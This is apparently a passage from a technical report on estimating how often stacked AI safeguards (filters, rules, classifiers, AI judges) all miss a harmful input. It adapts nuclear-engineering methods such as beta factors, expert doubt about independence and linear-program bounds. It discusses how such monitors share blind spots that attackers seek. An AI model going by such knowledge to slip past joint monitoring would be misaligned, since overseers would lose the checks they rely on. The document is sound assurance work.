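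AI safeguards are complex and novel, and they face attackers who look for shared weaknesses. If a tester follows the nuclear example and sets γ, the allowance for common causes, at one in 1,000, γ alone is as large as the additive bound from the 3,000 clean layer tests, so assuming independence apart from common causes gains nothing. With γ at one in 10,000, the bound under that assumption is a tenth of the additive one.

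When common causes prevent a system from meeting its target, ONR wants at least two independent safety measures. A draft revision of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* keeps this approach and warns that redundancy doesn't protect against design errors, software errors or large fires that affect several parts at once. An assessor then has to ask how independent the two measures are.

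### The beta factor

Reliability engineers usually express the allowance as a share of each component's failures. K. N. Fleming introduced this beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from common causes, and the model assumes that every component fails when such a cause occurs. For k layers that each have a miss rate of p, and rare misses, the joint miss rate is about

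βp + ((1 − β)p)ᵏ.

The first term is γ, written as a share of the miss rate. If p is 0.1% and β is 1%, γ is 10⁻⁵. The first term stays the same however many components there are, and whether the system takes a vote or needs only one working component.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives β ranges of 0.5% to 5% for the units that process signals, and 1% to 10% for sensors and for parts, such as valves, that carry out the safety action. Engineers choose a value by answering 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, differences in design and staff training. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many questions are ambiguous, that the scores seem arbitrary, and that improving the answers to a few questions doesn't change β. In an older checklist, proposed by Humphreys in 1987, engineers grade eight factors. β is 30% if every factor gets the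 worst grade and 0.1% if every factor gets the best. Both checklists rely on expert judgement, and neither was made for language models.

In the three-layer example, the additive argument and the 3,000 clean tests show at 95% confidence that the best layer misses at most 0.1% of inputs. If common causes account for at most a share β of that layer's misses, the stack's failure rate is at most about β × 0.1%, because the product of the three layers' miss rates adds only 10⁻⁹.

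| Assumed β | Where the value comes from | Bound for the stack | About one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Lowest IEC 61508 value for signal-processing units | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 200,000 |
| 5% | Highest value for signal-processing units | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 20,000 |
| 10% | Highest value for sensors and valves | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 |
| 46% | Two AI judges in Yang's study | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,200 |
| 100% | Complete overlap | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1,000 |

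The 46% comes from fitting the model to the two Claude judges with equal miss rates. Using a β from the IEC standard for such a pair would make the bound far too low. For Yang's rule layer and one of these judges, the estimated β is zero, but their seven joint misses are too few to show that the true value is small.

The ratio form assumes that the common-cause rate falls whenever the layers improve. In the earlier example of a format that no layer could read, β rose from 0.5% to 50% as the developers lowered each layer's miss rate from 10% to 0.1%. A tester who kept using the old β would have set γ at 5 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times too low.

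The model also works poorly for layers of very different quality. Rausand and Lundteigen explain that engineers in that case apply β to the geometric mean of the failure rates, which can give unrealistic results unless the rates are similar. For two layers that miss 0.01% and 10% of inputs, the geometric mean is 0.32%. With a β of 10%, the common-cause rate would be 0.032%, about three times the better layer's miss rate. Applying β to the better layer's miss rate avoids this.

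### A ceiling on the miss correlation

A tester can also assume that the miss correlation between two layers is at most some value ρ_max and put ρ_max into the earlier correlation formula. With miss rates of 0.1% and a ρ_max of 0.1, the bound is 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the product of the miss rates but a tenth of the Fréchet bound. When both layers have the same low miss rate p, the correlation adds about ρ_max × p to the product, so a ρ_max of 0.1 has nearly the same effect as a β of 10%.

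The same ceiling on correlation works for the three-layer stack if it applies to every pair of layers. The stack can't fail more often than any two of its layers miss together, so the tester can use the pair with the lowest bound. The 3,000 clean tests allow the most joint misses when all three miss rates are 0.1%, so the bound for the stack is also 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. The bound doesn't use the product of all three miss rates, because limits on pairwise correlation don't determine how often all three layers miss together.

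A tester may have grounds to cap the correlation between one pair of layers but know nothing about the other pairs. Suppose a correlation of at most 0.1 is plausible between the filter and the rules, while the classifier's relation to both is unknown. Using the Fréchet bound for the classifier raises the stack's bound only to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues calculate how often a pressure tank's safety system fails under full independence, unknown dependence, and a mixture of assumptions for different parts of the system. Earlier work on the same tank had found that assuming independence underestimates the failure probability.

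The ceiling on correlation needs evidence at the miss rates the layers will have in use. For two layers that each miss 0.1% of inputs, showing a correlation of at most 0.1 takes about 30,000 tests of both layers together, with no input missed by both. Those same tests would directly establish the joint bound of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. The limit of about 0.09 on the correlation between Yang's rule layer and one judge isn't evidence for a ceiling at such low miss rates, because both layers missed more than 10% of the actions.

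Even a low ceiling on correlation may rule nothing out. The earlier pair of layers, with miss rates of 0.1% and 10%, can't have a correlation above 0.095, so a ceiling of 0.1 doesn't help and the tester should use the Fréchet bound.

### An expert's doubt about independence

Littlewood and Povyakalo developed a different approach in response to the two-channel safety system described earlier. Engineers involved in licensing that system had multiplied cautious failure rates for the two channels, one in 10,000 and one in 100, to reach the required one in a million. This calculation relied on caution about each channel to offset optimism about how often both would fail together, and it did not establish how confident anyone could be in the result.

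In Littlewood and Povyakalo's method, an expert estimates how likely it is that the channels are "not worse than independent", meaning that their joint failure rate is at most p_A × p_B. This covers a range of rates, including those of channels that rarely fail together. They consider it reasonable to be 90% sure that the rate falls in this range, but not that the channels are exactly independent, which is a single point within it.

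Let d be the expert's doubt, the probability that the channels are worse than independent, and let p_A be the failure rate of the better channel. If the channels are not worse than independent, the system's failure rate is at most p_A × p_B. If they are worse, it can still be no higher than p_A. The probability that the system fails on the next demand is therefore at most

p_A p_B (1 − d) + p_A d.

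For two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands, and a doubt of 10%, this is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁴, almost all of which comes from the doubt. The formula has the same shape as the common-cause allowance, with p_A × d in place of γ. But γ is how often a cause occurs, while d is the probability that the expert is wrong about this particular system. The failure rate is one in a million or less on every kind of day if the expert is right, but it can be one in 1,000 if the expert is wrong.

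### How clean system tests reduce the doubt

This difference makes whole-stack tests more useful, because they can show which of the two cases is more likely. Suppose the system passes all of 2,000 tests. A system with a failure rate of one in a million would do so 99.8% of the time, but one with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would do so only 13.5% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, passing the tests therefore raises the probability that the system has the lower failure rate.

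The expert hasn't said how bad the system would be if the doubt were justified, so Littlewood and Povyakalo look for the assumption that gives the highest expected failure rate after the tests. Before any tests, the worst assumption is a failure rate of p_A. After clean tests, a system that bad is unlikely, and assuming a somewhat better system, which could more easily have passed, gives a higher expected failure rate. In the example, the worst assumption is a failure rate of 0.054%, at which the system would pass 2,000 tests about a third of the time. Under this assumption, the doubt falls from 10% to at most 3.65%, and the probability of failure on the next demand is at most 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, a fifth of what it was before testing.

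This is an expected failure probability given the expert's beliefs, not a 95% confidence limit. It averages over a likely good case and an unlikely bad one. After the 2,000 clean tests, an expert with the same 10% doubt could still believe there is a 5% chance that the failure rate is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, 18 times the expected value. Littlewood and Povyakalo point out that their result is conservative only for the average, and that many assessors may find the worst-case assumption too optimistic in other respects, since it assigns zero probability to failure rates above 0.054%.

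The expected value is the right number for estimating how many harmful inputs will get through, if the expert's beliefs are sound. A regulator who wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on those beliefs can use the additive rule. Under that rule, adding 2,000 clean whole-stack tests to the 3,000 layer tests lowers the 95% bound from 0.10% to 0.06%.

### What the licensing claim would have needed

The engineers' original claim fails under this method, however many tests the system passes. The failure rates they claim for the channels multiply to exactly the target of one in a million, so any doubt about independence raises the expected failure rate above the target. To allow for that doubt, they would have to claim lower failure rates for the channels.

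Littlewood and Povyakalo therefore assume that one channel fails at most once in 10,000 demands and the other at most once in 1,000. The product is one in 10 million, ten times better than the target of one in a million. With 10% doubt, the system needs 43,667 clean tests to support a claim that it meets the target. With 5% doubt it needs about 21,100, and with 1% doubt only 1,055. So few tests are needed at 1% doubt because the expected failure rate before any tests is already 1.1 in a million, close to the target.

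A regulator can also work backwards to find how much doubt the claim allows. The next table does this for two pairs of channels. In each pair, the failure rates multiply to one in 10 million.

| Clean system tests | Highest doubt allowed, channels at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ | Highest doubt allowed, channels at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| 50,000 | 11.3% | 14.1% |
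| 100,000 | 21.1% | 21.2% |

With few system tests, unequal channels allow much more doubt than equal ones, because the better channel almost meets the target alone. Littlewood and Povyakalo note that relying on this defeats the purpose of redundancy, which is to build a very reliable system from moderately reliable parts. With 100,000 clean tests, unequal channels no longer have this advantage. That is far fewer than the 3 million clean tests needed to show a failure rate of one in a million at 95% confidence, although the two claims are not equivalent.

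The method is only as good as the value of d. Littlewood and Povyakalo found that safety engineers and regulators were willing to put numbers on their confidence in independence, usually citing their knowledge of how a system was designed and built. It is unclear whether these numbers are better than guesses. Their only experimental figure comes from Knight and Leveson's programs. In 139 of 162 pairs, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the programs were no worse than independent, which suggests a doubt of about 14%. But programs that rarely fail may pass this test because there are too few failures to detect dependence, so the true share of worse-than-independent pairs could be higher.

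Operators could collect better evidence by recording every case in which one channel fails and the other saves the system. Littlewood and Povyakalo knew of no published data of this kind. They suggest that an assessor could instead calculate the highest doubt each successful earlier system would have tolerated and apply the smallest of these values to a new system. This would make the new assessment at least as strict as the earlier ones, but it wouldn't show that the earlier ones were strict enough.

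The basic calculation also assumes that the channels' failure rates are known, but in the three-layer example the tester has only upper bounds. Littlewood and Povyakalo propose replacing the unknown rates with conservative expected values, which adds another set of expert beliefs. Because of these limitations, they see the method mainly as a way to challenge other people's claims. A regulator can tell a developer how small the doubt would have to be for the claim to hold, and ask what justifies so little doubt.

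This challenge can be hard to answer for AI safeguards. If two AI judges have already missed many of the same inputs in tests, they almost certainly fail together more often than independent judges would, so d is close to 1 and the formula gives a result close to the better judge's miss rate. A low d is more plausible for a rule layer and a judge, but the developer would still need whole-stack tests to get the expected failure rate near the product of their miss rates.

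### Using joint tests of some layers

Sometimes a developer can run two layers together but not the whole stack, for instance because each pair was available at a different stage of development. The results then contain direct evidence of dependence, and the tester can look for the highest stack failure rate that is consistent with them. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes a method for doing this, which works as follows for a stack of three layers:

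1. List the eight possible patterns of catches and misses, from "all three catch the input" to "all three miss it".
2. Calculate a confidence interval for each measured rate, such as the filter's miss rate or the rate at which the filter and the rules both miss. Split the error allowance between all the intervals.
3. Among all ways of assigning probabilities to the eight patterns that keep every rate within its interval, find the one with the highest probability that all three layers miss.

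Each measured rate is a sum of pattern probabilities. For example, the filter's miss rate is the total probability of the four patterns in which the filter misses. This makes the search a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The number of patterns doubles with each layer, but remains manageable for stacks of up to about eight layers.

With 95% confidence, all the intervals contain the true rates. When they do, the true probabilities of the eight patterns are among the candidates, so the maximum is at least the true failure rate. The method requires independently drawn inputs but no assumption about how the layers' misses are related. The bound is also as tight as the supplied rates allow, because some joint distribution consistent with the intervals reaches the maximum.

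The researchers applied the method to four AI agents that used the same model and had each attempted the same 717 missions. They wanted a lower bound on the share of missions in which all four agents met their requirements, so they minimised instead of maximising. Using the success rates of single agents and pairs, they could certify a reliability of 24.55%. Adding the rates at which three agents succeeded together raised this bound to 41.16% without requiring any new missions.

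The observed rate was 53.28%, well above both floors. Most of the gap comes from sampling error, because exact single and pairwise rates would have put the reliability between 50.8% and 55.7%. Since all four agents had attempted the same missions, the tester could also count the 382 missions in which all four succeeded. A Clopper–Pearson bound on that count gives a floor of about 50%, higher than both floors from the linear program. The method is therefore meant for cases in which nobody has run the whole system.

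### A three-layer example with pairwise tests

A hypothetical stack has three layers, a filter, a set of rules and a classifier. A tester runs each pair of layers on a separate sample of 1,000 harmful inputs, and each layer misses 10% of its inputs. The filter and the rules both miss 12 inputs, the filter and the classifier both miss 15, and the rules and the classifier both miss 40. Even if we treat these rates as exact, they are consistent with many joint distributions. The table shows the two extremes.

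| Layers that miss the input | Share of inputs, best case | Share of inputs, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Filter only | 7.3% | 8.5% |
| Rules only | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Classifier only | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Filter and rules only | 1.2% | 0% |
| Filter and classifier only | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Rules and classifier only | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0% | 1.2% |

The stack's failure rate can't exceed the lowest of the three pairwise rates, 1.2%. It reaches this worst case if the classifier misses every input that gets past both the filter and the rules. Multiplying the three miss rates would give 0.1%.

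For three layers that usually catch the input, the linear program always gives the lowest pairwise rate, so the tester doesn't need software. After allowing for sampling error, the bound for the stack is the lowest of the three pairwise upper bounds. If the tester plans to use only these three bounds, each gets a third of the error allowance, and the filter-and-rules pair gives a bound of about 2.2% for the stack. The full procedure, with upper and lower limits for all six rates, would give 2.4%. Both are far below the bound of about 11% that the single-layer results support.

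If the tester could run all three layers on the same 1,000 inputs and three got past the whole stack, the bound would be 0.77%. Pairwise tests are thus a substitute for whole-stack tests, and they have the same limits at low failure rates. If none of the three pairs shares a miss in 1,000 joint tests each, the linear program gives a bound of 0.41%. The additive rule gives a tighter bound, 0.10%, because all 3,000 clean joint tests count towards one total. For a stack of two layers, joint tests of the pair are whole-stack tests, so the linear program adds nothing.

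### Why more data can make a fitted model worse

A tester can close the gap between the best and worst case by assuming a statistical model of how the components depend on each other. A common choice, the one-factor Gaussian copula, assumes that all the dependence comes from a single hidden quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, such as an input's difficulty. The tester fits the model to the single and pairwise rates, then uses it to calculate one value for how often all the components fail or succeed together. The bootstrap can provide a confidence bound by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies.

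*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* proves that the chance of such a bound being valid can approach zero as the sample grows. Suppose the model fits every measured rate but overstates the probability that all components work by Δ. With n tests, the lower confidence bound lies below the model's value by a margin that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, while Δ stays the same because it comes from the form of the model. Once the margin is much smaller than Δ, the bound almost always lies above the true reliability and is therefore invalid.

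In the researchers' example, three components each work 60% of the time, and both components in any pair work 46.5% of the time. The fitted model implies that all three work 39.2% of the time. Another joint distribution has the same single and pairwise rates, but all three work only 33.0% of the time, so single and pairwise results aren't enough to tell the two distributions apart.

They then simulated both distributions 200 times at each of four sample sizes and checked how often a nominal 95% bound from the fitted model was valid.

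| Tests per simulation | Bound valid when the model is correct | Bound valid when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

The bound from the linear program was valid in all 1,600 simulations. An earlier version of the paper reported a similar collapse from simulations in which the model was correct. A later version replaced that design because it couldn't produce the effect.

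For a stack, the dangerous error is the opposite one, underestimating the failure rate. If the same percentages are miss rates, the fitted model implies that the stack fails on 39.2% of inputs, but the true rate could be as high as 46.5%. That happens if any input that gets past two of the layers also gets past the third. More tests of single layers and pairs would narrow the interval around 39.2% without revealing the error.

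The same problem arises if a tester estimates β from pairs of layers and uses it to calculate how often three layers miss together. The beta-factor model assumes that misses are independent apart from common causes that defeat every layer, and pairwise data can't confirm that assumption. The researchers therefore use the fitted model's result only as a diagnostic. If that result differs widely from the linear program's bound, joint tests of more layers may be worth the effort.
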